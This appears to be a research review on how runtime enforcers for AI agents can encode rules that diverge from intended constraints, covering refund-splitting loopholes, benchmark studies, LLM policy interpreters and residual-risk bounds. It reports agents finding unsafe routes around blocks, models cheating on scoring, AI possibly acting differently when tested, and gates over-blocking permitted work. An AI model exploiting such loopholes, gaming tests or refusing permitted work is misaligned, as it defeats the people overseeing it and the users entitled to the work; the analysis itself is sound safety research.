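Sistla and colleagues wrote a policy of 24 rules for agents that work on software, together with many lists of exemptions. People can easily overlook a gap in a policy of that size. The researchers therefore also wrote seven shorter statements and proved in Lean that all of them hold for every sequence of actions the policy allows, however long. Three of the seven are:

- If the agent starts without secret data, data labelled secret never enter its working context.
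- After the agent has seen sensitive or untrusted data, it cannot gain higher system privileges.
- The agent cannot modify protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.

J is the set of traces that satisfy all seven statements. The proof establishes that φ ⊆ J. Someone must still judge whether J ⊆ I before concluding that the policy allows only what people meant, φ ⊆ I. The proof helps because a person can assess seven statements more easily than 24 interacting rules. But the statements refer to labels that people assign to files, so they do not protect a confidential file that nobody labelled.

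The proofs also cannot show whether a policy is too strict, because one that blocked every action would satisfy all seven statements. To check for this, Sistla and colleagues replayed 1,590 harmless runs, and Tether blocked 74 of them (4.7%). It also blocked all 344 attacks in the test. However, they had refined the policy on benchmark runs, so a policy facing new tasks might do worse. They had also limited the test to actions Tether can model. An agent that writes malicious code into a file it has permission to edit would violate none of the seven statements.

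In 17 of the 74 blocked runs, a search command had opened secret files along with many others, and Tether assumed that the agent had read them. Tether misread the action in these runs, and the rule itself could be right. In another 50, the agent had edited a protected file, sometimes while installing a package, and in seven it had contacted an undeclared website. Sistla and colleagues defend those 57 blocks because the task had not requested the actions, but the benchmark counts the same runs as harmless. Better monitoring would not resolve this disagreement, because it is about which constraint was intended.

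### What happens when the policies run

τ-bench is a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests with tools, under a written policy. Dantas and colleagues describe one study in which an enforcer blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The review calls this loss of useful work the "verifier tax".

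The result shows that a high blocking rate may mean little for whole tasks, but it does not measure specification error. The rules may have failed to cover the other routes, which would be specification error. The enforcer may also have missed violations of rules it did have, or the agents may have been unable to finish the tasks once it blocked their preferred route. The two percentages do not separate these causes. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on a single study and needs independent replication.

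Their measure of success, the safe success rate, also depends on φ, since it is the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly with a plan that satisfies φ. If the refund company used this measure with its per-call rule, it would count a task as a safe success even if the agent split the $600 refund a customer was owed into two payments and made both without approval.

#### Right and wrong blocks

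*Reason Less, Verify More* separates the causes more clearly. It adds four gates to an airline agent built on GPT-4o mini, a small and inexpensive model. Over 250 trials, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a repeat with 750 trials gave almost the same improvement. The gates helped because the airline's tools carried out any well-formed request, including cancellations that the policy forbade. In 78% of the failures without gates, the final database was wrong although no tool had reported an error.

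The researchers then audited individual gates by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. The cancellation gate was right in all 161 of its blocks. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of its 42, because the reference solution made the changes it blocked. The baggage gate ran exactly as written, but it was far too strict. Because the overall success rate had improved, an operator who saw only that figure would have had no reason to suspect a problem with the gate.

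This audit examines only blocked calls, so it can reveal rules that are too strict but not rules that are too permissive. The standard also slightly favors the gates, because blocking any write absent from the reference solution counts as correct, even if the policy would have allowed that write.

Other failures in the same study did not come from a wrong rule. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which kept trying without finding an acceptable plan and failed all five trials. In a separate retail test, the gates slightly lowered the success rate, largely because a bug made the encoded version of a sound policy too strict, so it blocked corrected requests that the retail tools would have accepted.

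#### When evaluators disagree

Evaluators of agents also apply a specification of correct behaviour, and these specifications can differ. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 customer-service episodes on the airline and retail tasks of a later version of τ-bench. A language model that judged the transcripts twice gave the same verdict both times in 98.2% of episodes, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring in only 56.2%.

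Human annotators found 11 episodes in which the agent changed the database when the policy did not allow it. The judge passed 10 or all 11 of these, depending on what it was given to read, and a stronger judge passed six. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the task called for a change with whether one occurred.

That program had the advantage of using the benchmark's answer key to determine whether a change was due. A deployed service usually has no such key. The program's rule is also very permissive. If a task calls for a $50 refund and the agent pays $5,000, the program records the action as correct.

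Im also tested gates that checked the evidence before each change, asked the agent to correct rejected requests, or ended the episode. Without gates, forbidden changes occurred in 11.1% of episodes, and none of the gates reduced that rate significantly. In several episodes that Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary supplied to them left out facts such as the order's status and the customer's authentication. This was an input error, like the missing approvals in the AgentDojo recordings, and a better-worded rule would not have fixed it. It explains the wrongly rejected requests better than it explains the forbidden changes that still got through.

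### Agents that search for a way through

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes an enforcer designed without assumptions about how an agent reasons or what it will attempt. The guarantee does assume that the policy faithfully represents what the user intended, so it doesn't cover unsafe actions that the policy permits.

Even a small gap between φ and I can matter. If people meant to forbid only a few of the behaviours that φ allows, an agent may still find them more often than it would by acting at random. It looks for a way to finish its task, and when the enforcer blocks one attempt, it can try another.

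Let G be the set of traces that complete the task. The relevant comparison is between two shares:

- Among all the traces that φ allows, the share outside I is |φ \ I| / |φ|.
- Among the allowed traces that also complete the task, the share outside I is |G ∩ (φ \ I)| / |G ∩ φ|.

Suppose φ allows 1,000 traces, including ten that people meant to forbid. An agent that picks a trace at random has a 1% chance of picking one of those ten. Now suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 traces complete the task, and that eight of those 20 are among the ten people meant to forbid. An agent that picks at random from the 20 has a 40% chance of picking a trace that people meant to forbid, although φ has not changed.

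In some cases, every trace that completes the agent's task violates I. Suppose a customer demands $600, a manager refuses to approve it, and the agent has instructions to satisfy the customer. No trace that the company would accept gives her $600. Under the original per-call rule, the agent can still pay $300 twice, or $500 and then $100. An agent that keeps searching until it succeeds will therefore produce a trace that satisfies φ but violates I.

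The argument depends on the forbidden behaviour being useful for the task. This is often true, because people tend to write rules against things somebody would otherwise have a reason to do. A limit on refunds is necessary because generous refunds please customers. Searching does not make the forbidden behaviour more likely when that behaviour doesn't help with the task. An agent trying to pay a refund gains nothing by deleting the customer database, so a gap in the rule against deletion would matter less for that task.

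Repeated attempts also make an imperfect enforcer weaker. If each unsafe attempt has a 94% chance of being blocked, and an agent makes ten independent attempts, the probability that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46%.

Real attempts are not independent. An agent may repeat the same blocked call without success, as one did in the gate study, or it may use the rejection message to make a better attempt.

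The τ-bench result is consistent with the argument, since agents found other unsafe routes after the enforcer blocked them, but it doesn't show how many of those routes the rules permitted. Related evidence comes from scoring rules used by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. The estimate it published for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 was longer if runs in which the model cheated counted as successes than if they counted as failures. Such runs can meet the written test for success without being what people meant by success. This shows that a capable model can exploit a written criterion, but because a scorer doesn't block anything, it doesn't show how often the model would get around an enforcer. Agents also exceeded the boundaries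 of their tests in several incidents in 2026.

#### Would a better-trained agent respect the purpose?

The main objection is that agents may learn to respect the evident purpose of a rule. Like the employee who would never split a refund, such an agent would consider only behaviours that people meant to allow. The refund trial described earlier gives this some support, since most of the agents completed the required steps after the guard stopped them from paying too early.

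Soteria's results without guardrails are mixed on whether more capable models follow rules more reliably. On the airline tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 committed 11 violations, compared with 25 to 29 for three smaller models. On the retail tasks it committed 17, compared with 13 to 25 for the others, and on Toolathlon it committed 34, compared with 32 to 42. These were violations of the written rules, so they do not measure how often an agent would use a loophole. But they give little reason to assume that greater capability alone will make agents respect a rule's purpose.

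Training might succeed where capability alone does not. But the enforcement guarantee would not cover the agent's restraint, so the company would need separate evidence that the agent will stay restrained under pressure, such as when a customer keeps insisting.

Engineers can also give agents less reason to search for ways around a policy. When Soteria blocks a call, it shows the agent the remaining steps of a plan, which often include an acceptable way to finish. On the airline tasks with GPT-5.4 mini, adding the monitor to verified plans raised the share of tasks completed successfully without violations from 50% to 60%. Showing the plan helps only if an acceptable way to finish exists. If the manager has refused the $600 refund, the agent should tell the customer no, but an agent scored only on completed refunds gets no credit for doing so.

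## Rules in ordinary language applied by their purpose

A company cannot count on its agent to respect the purpose of a rule, but it could have the enforcer apply the rule according to its purpose. The company would leave the policy in ordinary language, add the reason for it, and have an interpreter judge each request. The interpreter could be a person, but AI agents act so quickly that it will usually be another language model. This approach avoids the errors people can make when they translate a policy into a formula.

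### The refund policy with an interpreter

Suppose the refund company gives its interpreter the policy "A manager must approve before any customer receives more than $500 in refunds in a day", and adds that the purpose is to have a person look at any large loss before it happens. The interpreter has access to the day's payments, so when a customer who received $300 in the morning asks for another $300, it adds the two amounts and blocks the second. It may also catch cases that nobody listed, such as a customer with two accounts or an agent that pays half in cash and half in store credit.

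The next day, the agent describes a second $300 payment as "a correction to this morning's refund". The interpreter takes the new payment as a replacement for the old one and lets it through. With a formal rule on the running total, an engineer can prove that no customer receives more than the limit plus any approved excess, provided that the records are right. No one can prove this in advance for the interpreter, because its verdict depends on a great many learned parameters and on how the agent words the request. If it has caught a thousand split refunds, it will probably catch the next one, but it may not.

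An interpreter can also make mistakes that the crude per-call rule would prevent. It might decide that the policy exists to prevent fraud, that a customer with a moving story is plainly honest, and that she can therefore have $5,000. It also can't use facts it doesn't have, such as an approval the manager gave by telephone and didn't record.

### What the company trades

With a formal rule, every trace that the enforcer releases lies in φ, but φ may not lie inside the intended constraint, I. Let J be the set of traces that the interpreter would release. Every released trace lies in J by definition, but this gives the company no assurance that the trace lies in I, because nobody can write J down or inspect it. J may not even be fixed, since a language model can answer the same request differently at different times.

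| | Formal rule | Rule in ordinary language with an interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| **Certain** | The enforcer carries out φ | The wording of the policy, which a manager can read |
| **Uncertain** | Whether φ matches what people meant | Whether the interpreter will apply the policy as people meant |
| **A case nobody foresaw** | Gets whatever verdict the formula implies | Can get the verdict that the purpose suggests |
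| **A mistake** | Recurs in every similar case until someone edits the rule | May come and go with the wording of the request |

If all mistakes are equally serious, the interpreter is better only when its error rate is lower than the formula's. Suppose the company handles 10,000 requests in a month and the per-call formula gets 50 of them wrong. An interpreter that is right 99% of the time makes about 100 mistakes. To do better than the formula, it would have to be right more than 99.5% of the time. If the agent searches for gaps and discovers that split refunds go through, the formula's 50 mistakes could become 500. But an agent can also search for wording that persuades an interpreter.

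The company can combine the two by letting the interpreter refuse requests that the formula allows, but not permit requests that the formula blocks. Released traces then lie in both φ and J, so the guarantee for φ still holds. The interpreter will stop most split refunds, and even when it fails, no single call can exceed $500. However, the formula still blocks the $600 refund that the manager approved.

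### Text and purpose in law

Lawyers have disagreed about this trade-off for much longer than engineers have. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal tasks for language models, describes textualism as the view that only the text of a statute should count. Other approaches also consider its purpose, its history or what the legislature intended.

*The Governance Misspecification Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, connects this debate to AI safety. Lawmakers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use a term or number that stands in for it, called a proxy. The paper defines governance misspecification as occurring when a legal rule relies unsuccessfully on such a proxy.

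Its first example is the philosopher H.L.A. Hart's rule "no vehicles in the park". If the purpose is to protect visitors from diesel fumes, the rule is over-inclusive, because it also bans electric cars. If the purpose is to keep out loud music, the rule is under-inclusive, because people can bring loudspeakers without a vehicle. The paper takes these terms, which correspond to "too strict" and "too permissive", from the legal theorist Frederick Schauer. The rule could serve safety, clean air, quiet or some mixture of them, and an interpreter who picks the wrong purpose will misapply it even though its text is clear.

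Schauer defends some rules that fit their purpose imperfectly. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour forbids some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving, but drivers and police can apply it far more consistently than the rule "drive safely".

One of the paper's historical cases resembles the split refund. A 1967 treaty banned the United States and the Soviet Union from placing nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full circle, so they were never "in orbit". In 1979, the two countries agreed on a ban that covered such missiles.

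Human interpreters sometimes follow a rule's wording even when it defeats the rule's purpose. In 1992 the US Congress required makers of digital audio recorders to pay royalties, but its definition of a digital recording excluded anything on a computer's hard drive. When record companies sued the maker of an early MP3 player, the court exempted the device because the text was plain, though it recognised that doing so would "effectively eviscerate the Act". By contrast, courts eventually read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act more narrowly than its literal wording, which made it a crime to break a website's terms of service, but only after prosecutors had charged several people. The paper uses cases selected to illustrate failures and does not count the rules that worked, so it cannot show how often legal proxies fail.

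It proposes four remedies:

- **Do without the proxy where possible.** America's main antitrust statute simply declares contracts in restraint of trade illegal. The cost is more discretion for whoever applies the rule.
- **State the purpose in the rule.** Lawmakers can also instruct courts to read every provision in its light. The paper concedes that there is little empirical evidence on whether such clauses work.
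- **Review the rule regularly.** Agencies often treat existing reviews as box-ticking.
- **Update it quickly.** In October 2023 US regulators restricted two chips that Nvidia had adapted to comply with export controls issued a year earlier.

Updating a threshold only helps while the proxy still tracks the purpose. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of computers above a certain speed. It raised the threshold from 195 million operations per second in 1991 to 85,000 million in 2000. By then buyers could link many cheap machines into a cluster faster than most supercomputers, so no threshold would have worked. The government did not replace this measure of speed until 2006.

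### Can a language model follow a purpose?

There is good evidence that language models consider a rule's purpose as well as its text. In *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) gave models and people short stories about rules, including a restaurant's ban on dogs that was meant to prevent disturbance. A blind customer's well-trained guide dog violates the text of the ban without causing a disturbance. A badly behaved pet monkey does cause one, though the text doesn't cover monkeys. Both text and purpose affected the models' judgements, as they did people's. This held for stories written after the models' training data ended, so the models were not just repeating published answers. In one experiment, the median correlation between models' and people's average ratings was about 0.91.

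The same experiments show that the execution can be unsteady. Nunes and colleagues ran each model under two instructions, to answer within four seconds or to reflect for 15 seconds, though neither changed how long the model computed. Gemini Pro 1.5 found a violation in 54% of cases of the guide-dog type under the first instruction and 70% under the second. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did not change significantly. These models are old, but a follow-up also found effects in all four of the newer, smaller models it tested.

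An interpreter can also take a rule's purpose too far. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), He, Nadeem and colleagues had GPT-4 play a lift operator governed by Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids letting a human come to harm. When told that the city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, the model chose to lock a couple in the lift for their own safety.

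### Classifiers that read a policy

Companies already use interpreters of this sort to moderate content. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts its model with traditional safety classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. These classifiers are not given the policy behind the labels, so changing the policy means retraining them. The gpt-oss-safeguard model receives the policy and the content together, reasons about them, and gives a verdict, so a developer can change its behaviour by editing the policy.

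OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if it matched the reference labels for every policy. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that the larger version succeeded in 46.3% of cases, slightly ahead of the much bigger GPT-5 at 43.2%. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, possibly because the examples contain decisions about borderline cases that the policy's writers never put into words.

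*SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) used longer policies and examined where models go wrong. Models were given 1,000 conversations, each with three policies of increasing difficulty, and had to list every rule the conversation broke.

| Policy | Average number of rules | GPT-5.5, exact list | Claude Opus 4.7, exact list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 16 | 54.0% | 58.1% |
| Rules with exceptions and conditions | 29 | 35.3% | 30.4% |
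| The same structure in invented terminology | 33 | 12.9% | 13.7% |

An exact list is a demanding standard because one misjudged rule makes it wrong. If mistakes on different rules were independent, GPT-5.5's 54% on 16 rules would mean that it judged each rule correctly about 96% of the time. Its 35.3% on 29 rules implies about the same accuracy per rule, so much of the drop may come from the longer policy. Language models produced the reference labels, although experts agreed with over 90% of the sample they reviewed. Developers have since released stronger models.

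The types of error may persist after the scores are out of date. Models matched a keyword without checking who had said it or whether the speaker was denying it, and they applied exceptions because of one suggestive phrase. At the refund company, a customer who writes "your manager approved my last refund" could trigger the exception for approved refunds.

Smaller, specialised models are faster, and their developers report high accuracy. *Jev-Guard* (2026) describes a model that first selects the relevant policy from an editable tree and then classifies the content under it. The model classified 93.72% of 7,033 cases correctly, leaving about 440 errors. Selecting the policy is another source of error, since the model chose the right path through the tree 93.10% of the time.

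### Stress tests of published specifications

AI developers also write rules for their models in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, is a long public document that describes how the company's models should behave, with principles and worked examples. OpenAI trains its models to follow the document, so an ambiguity in the text can make their behaviour inconsistent.

Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for such ambiguities by creating situations in which good principles conflict:

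1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations.
2. Three language models wrote requests that set the two values against each other, along with versions in which the user leans towards one side. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will "definitely" halve IT costs, with no caveats.
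3. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request.
4. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), once for each of the two values.
5. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the twelve scores, taken for whichever value divides the models more.

The study set its threshold for high disagreement at 1.5, which is the disagreement when half the models score 3 and half score 6. Of about 300,000 varied scenarios, more than 70,000 produced substantial disagreement among most of the models.

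The method is based on the idea that models trained on the same text should give similar answers where the text settles the matter, while each falls back on its own habits where it does not. To test this, the researchers had three models judge the answers of five OpenAI models against the April 2025 Model Spec. An answer failed if most judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | 1,000 random scenarios | 1,000 scenarios that divided these models |
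|---|---|---|
| All five pass | 76.1% | 17.9% |
| At least one fails | 23.9% | 82.1% |
| All five fail | 1.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues regard the last row as a sign of faults in the document. If five models give very different answers and all of them fail, perhaps no answer could comply. All five models failed in 0.7% of scenarios in the group with the least disagreement and 9.7% in the group with the most.

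Part of this increase occurs because failures of every kind are more common in the divided scenarios. Among scenarios with at least one failure, all five models failed in 11 of 239 random ones (4.6%) and 51 of 821 divided ones (6.2%), which is not much higher. The individual cases are better evidence. In some, a model that helped with a risky but possibly legitimate request broke a safety principle, while a model that refused broke the instruction to "assume best intentions".

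The judges also had trouble with the text. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of answers, and overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One judge, o3, was also one of the models tested. Because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke conflict, the percentages do not measure how often the Model Spec fails in ordinary use.

Disagreement among interpreters therefore helps locate unclear wording. If five interpreters of the refund policy split three to two over a second payment of $300, somebody should ask the manager what was meant and rewrite the sentence. Agreement is much weaker evidence that the text is right. All five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, yet the judges found that the refusals broke the Model Spec's principles on presenting any point of view. The models had similar training, so they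 could easily share a misreading.

Interpreters can also agree because they were all told to read a rule the same way. In the study that included the lift, He and colleagues had five models judge real conversations against 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, Anthropic's list of principles for its models. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half the conversations. On the five most divisive rules, the models usually disagreed less when all were told to use the same method of interpretation. But if the company's policy read "no refund above $500" and every interpreter was told to read it literally, they could all agree to pay $300 twice, even if the limit was meant to apply to the total.

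### Which rules belong in an enforcer?

A company can use different approaches for different rules. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes six criteria for deciding whether a norm suits enforcement at run time. Here are the criteria applied to the refund limit and to another norm that many companies have, "treat customers fairly".

| Criterion | Run-time enforcement suits the norm if | Refund limit | "Treat customers fairly" |
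|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of harm | Someone must prevent the harm before the action | Yes | Unfairness may show only across many cases |
| Observability | A machine can see the necessary facts beforehand | Yes, if it has the day's total and all approvals | Often not |
| Rule determinacy | People can write the norm as a crisp rule | Yes | No |
| Need for judgement | Little social or ethical judgement is necessary | Yes | Judgement is central |
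| Reversibility | Mistakes are hard to undo | Yes | The company can correct many of them later |
| Clarity of evidence | A log can show what happened and who was responsible | Yes | Reviewers may read the same log differently |

Norms that score low on these criteria are handled by other means, for instance through the design of the system, later audits or human review. Koch gives the example of an agent that buys supplies for a company. A rule that only approved vendors may receive orders scores high. A requirement that the ranking of suppliers be fair and open to challenge scores low, so people audit the ranking periodically and review exceptions.

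The method is one researcher's proposal, and nobody has yet tested it on deployed agents. In the procurement example, its criteria also slightly favour a rule with a loophole. The rule requires human approval for purchases above €5,000, but an agent could avoid this by placing two orders of €3,000. The rule scores high because it is precise and easy to check, while a rule about the running total needs more information and is harder to write. However, Koch recommends checking separately whether a control keeps the meaning of the original norm and whether it accounts for accumulated actions, and either check could reveal the problem.

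The most difficult norms, such as a rule against sending a customer a cruel message, require judgement and also concern irreversible harm. Koch's default is to refer ambiguous decisions with serious consequences to a person. That works if such decisions are rare, but an agent that sends thousands of messages a day would overwhelm any reviewer. A company in that position will be tempted to use a language model as the interpreter, even though the model's mistakes would be hardest to correct in these cases.

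## Whether the remaining risk can be measured or removed

Whether the refund company uses a formula, an interpreter or both, some customers may still receive money that the manager would have refused. This can happen in two ways. The enforcer may fail to uphold φ, for instance because the agent finds a payment tool that bypasses it. Or the enforcer works, and the refunds satisfy φ but violate I, the intended constraint. For a trace τ that the system has executed,

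P(τ ∉ I) ≤ P(τ ∉ φ) + P(τ ∈ φ and τ ∉ I).

The first probability on the right is the enforcement failure rate, and the second is the specification gap. Their sum is only an upper bound, because a trace outside φ may still be acceptable. For example, if the enforcer crashes and lets through the $600 refund that the manager approved by telephone, the refund violates φ but is acceptable.

Suppose each trace is one customer's refunds on one day, and the enforcer's failure probability and the specification gap are both one in 1,000. The bound is then two in 1,000. If an engineer reduces the enforcer's failure probability to one in a million, the bound falls to 1.001 in 1,000, and no further work on the enforcer can bring it below one in 1,000. If the specification gap had been one in 100, the same improvement would have reduced the bound from 1.1% to 1.0001%.

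The gap would be zero if the enforced constraint allowed only intended behavior (φ ⊆ I), but no proof of enforcement establishes this. Otherwise, the size of the gap depends partly on the agent, because one that searches for ways around the rule makes it larger.

### A simulation with zero violations

In *SARC*, Besanson (2026) simulated an agent that places purchase orders. In each of 50 runs, the agent faced 1,000 orders with a median value of about €4,900, and any order above €50,000 needed approval. The agent was rewarded for the total amount it spent, which gave it a reason to break the rule. An average of 26.8 unapproved large orders per run went through when the company only audited orders afterwards, and none went through when an enforcer checked each order beforehand.

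Besanson then made the enforcer imperfect in two ways. Its predicate sometimes missed an order that the rule covered, and the enforcement process sometimes failed. The last column below is a simple prediction, 26.8 multiplied by the chance that at least one of these errors occurs.

| Predicate misses a violation | Enforcement fails | Violations per 1,000 orders | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
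| 1% | 1% | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 5% | 0% | 1.32 | 1.34 |
| 5% | 5% | 2.50 | 2.61 |
| 10% | 5% | 3.66 | 3.89 |

Besanson concludes that the remaining violations grow with the enforcer's errors and not with the number of opportunities to break the rule. The figures fit at least as well if violations depend on the product of the two. An enforcer that misses 10% of large orders would presumably let through twice as many if the agent faced twice as many. The simulation varied only the error rates here, so it does not test this.

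All of these figures are relative to φ, because the simulation counts a violation only when an order breaks the declared rule. If the company meant to review any purchase above €50,000 and the agent split an €80,000 purchase into two €40,000 orders, the simulation would record no violation. If the agent made five such purchases in every 1,000 orders, the worst case in the table would rise from 3.66 unwanted purchases to 8.66, and the perfect enforcer would let through five instead of none.

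Besanson acknowledges this limit, writing that a system whose predicate misstates an obligation "complies with the wrong rule". The paper's sample specification shows how easily that could happen. It cites the human oversight article of the EU's AI Act as the source of a rule that sends orders of €50,000 or more to a manager, though the Act does not mention that figure. An auditor could use the log to confirm that every such order went to a manager, but not that this satisfies the law.

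Other measures of residual risk also leave out the specification gap. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) divide the threat and its consequences by the effectiveness of the controls, which they define as the probability of catastrophe without the controls divided by the probability with them. For a warehouse robot, they calculate an effectiveness of 1.527, with the controls reducing the probability of catastrophe from about 77% to 50.6%. The final risk score of 2,563,283 has no unit, and they say such scores are useful only for comparison. The formula could account for a wrong rule if someone modelled the harm the rule allows as a catastrophe, but that person would already know about the error.

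### Estimating the gap from a sample

People can estimate the gap, but no program can compute it, because the intended constraint, I, is not written down. The company could draw a random sample of customer-days and ask the manager whether she meant to allow each one. She should see every payment the customer received that day and judge without consulting the rule. Her answers give an estimate of the total risk, and the enforcer's log shows which of the days she rejects had satisfied φ.

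Suppose she finds nothing wrong in n days. If the true rate of violations is p and the days are independent, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For small p, the left side is close to e^(−pn), so

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 clean days, the company can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. At two minutes a day, checking them takes the manager 100 hours. To lower the bound to one in a million, she would need three million clean days and 100,000 hours. If she finds one violation in n days, the bound rises to about 4.7/n.

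*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, says that if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver intervening, its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. The same formula shows that this claim is too strong. A car with exactly that failure rate would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure. With 95% confidence, the test supports only a bound of three failures in a million miles.

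The 3/n bound holds under three conditions, and each can easily fail.

The bound assumes that the days are independent samples. Suppose the 3,000 days come from 30 customers, with 100 days each, and each customer either always asks for split refunds or never does. The sample contains about as much information as 30 independent days, which gives a bound of about 10%.

The estimate applies only while the agent, the customers and the rule stay as they were during the sample. If the company installs a more capable agent, or a customer posts the two-account trick online, the estimate is out of date. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly note that other drivers may become more aggressive around self-driving cars once they are used to them. They also warn that an AI system might recognise a test and behave differently in it, which is a reason to sample from real operation.

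**Reliable judges.** If judges notice only a share d of the violations, the bound becomes 3/(dn). In the airline and retail study described earlier, a language model that judged transcripts passed at least ten of 11 forbidden changes, so d was at most 1/11. Even if the judge caught one in 11, the bound from 3,000 clean runs would be 1.1%.

The manager could save time by checking only days with more than one refund. This is a good way to find split refunds, but those days are not a random sample of all days, so the check gives no bound on other kinds of violation. The 3/n estimate is also of little use for harm that must not happen even once, because it requires either many real runs, during which the harm could occur, or a test environment that closely resembles them.

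### Can anyone prove that the gap is zero?

Suppose the company wants a proof instead of an estimate. An engineer shows that φ matches the policy document. To check the document, she compares it with the minutes of the meeting at which the manager set the limit, but whoever took the minutes may have misunderstood the manager. Each check relies on another statement of the intention, so the last check always relies on a statement that nobody has proved correct and that could be wrong, as half of the expert references in the CLEVER audit were.

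*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) lists four conditions under which an accepted safety proof guarantees that a deployed system is safe. These include that the program checking the proof is sound and that a description correctly ties the mathematical model to the deployed system. The definitions must also be adequate, because otherwise the proved statement may be true without expressing what people mean by safety. The soundness of the checking program is a mathematical statement, so someone could try to prove it. The adequacy of the definitions is not a purely mathematical claim, because it depends on whether they match what people mean.

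This regress rules out a purely mathematical proof that φ ⊆ I, but it does not show that the gap is above zero or that nobody could know it to be zero. A microwave oven's interlock, for example, has only four cases, since the door is open or closed and the power is on or off. A person can look at all four and say which she means to forbid. She is the authority on what she intends, so her verdict does not have to be checked against her intention as another document would. She might misread the question, but asking her again reduces that risk. The refund manager can't do the same because there are far too many possible days to review.

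The engineer can also check a rule against several sources instead of relying on a single chain of checks. If a policy document, a hazard analysis and the manager's answers on 50 difficult cases all support the same rule, she has good evidence for it even though she can't prove that any of them is right. That evidence is weaker if all three could share the same mistake.

#### The harm-specification theorem

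Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, makes a stronger claim: that complete specification of harm is impossible for any system where harm is defined outside its specification. The argument uses information theory. Let O be the true classification of situations as harmful or harmless, and let X be the specification. The entropy H(O) measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about O before reading the specification. The mutual information MI(O; X) measures how much of that uncertainty the specification removes. The theorem states that

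MI(O; X) < H(O),

so some uncertainty always remains. Young gives a proof sketch with two steps:

1. O is external to the specification system, so it contains information that the specification lacks.
2. If the specification captured O perfectly, it would fully determine O.

These contradict each other, so perfect capture is impossible.

The trouble is in step 1. By a standard identity,

MI(O; X) = H(O) − H(O | X),

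where H(O | X) is the uncertainty about O that remains after reading X. The theorem is therefore just another way of writing H(O | X) > 0, which means that O contains information that the specification lacks. Step 1 assumes exactly this, so the proof assumes its conclusion.

Being external does not guarantee that information is missing, so it cannot rescue the argument. If someone tosses a coin and writes the result on a piece of paper, the paper contains the whole bit even though the coin is external to it. Similarly, if the only open question about the refund limit is whether it applies per call or per day, the manager's decision is external to the rule, but the engineer can ask her and write down the answer. The theorem also fails when no situation is harmful, because H(O) is then zero and the theorem would require the mutual information to be negative, which is impossible.

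Young proposes the ratio MI(O; X) / H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values indicating a better-aligned system. But mutual information does not depend on which label means "allowed", so a rule that blocks every harmless action and allows every harmful one would score the maximum of 1.

The paper's argument about ambiguity is better. People use "harm" for physical injury, emotional distress and economic damage, and they weigh these differently. A doctor who can treat either five patients with moderate injuries or one with severe injuries may find no agreement on which choice does less harm. Young measures this spread of meanings as semantic entropy and conjectures that no formal system can guarantee alignment when that entropy is above zero. In support, Young again takes the existence of uncertainty as proof that a specification can't remove it. But where people do disagree, no single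 I exists, and any rule will be wrong by somebody's standard. A company can settle such a disagreement by giving one manager the final say, which is harder for a society to do.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026), another recent impossibility result, argues that no fixed formal verifier can certify every case that complies with a given policy once those cases become complex enough. The result takes the policy as given, so it would hold even if φ and I were identical.

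### The dispute over Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose combining three components. A world model predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. They write that collective deliberation should ideally determine the criteria in the specification.

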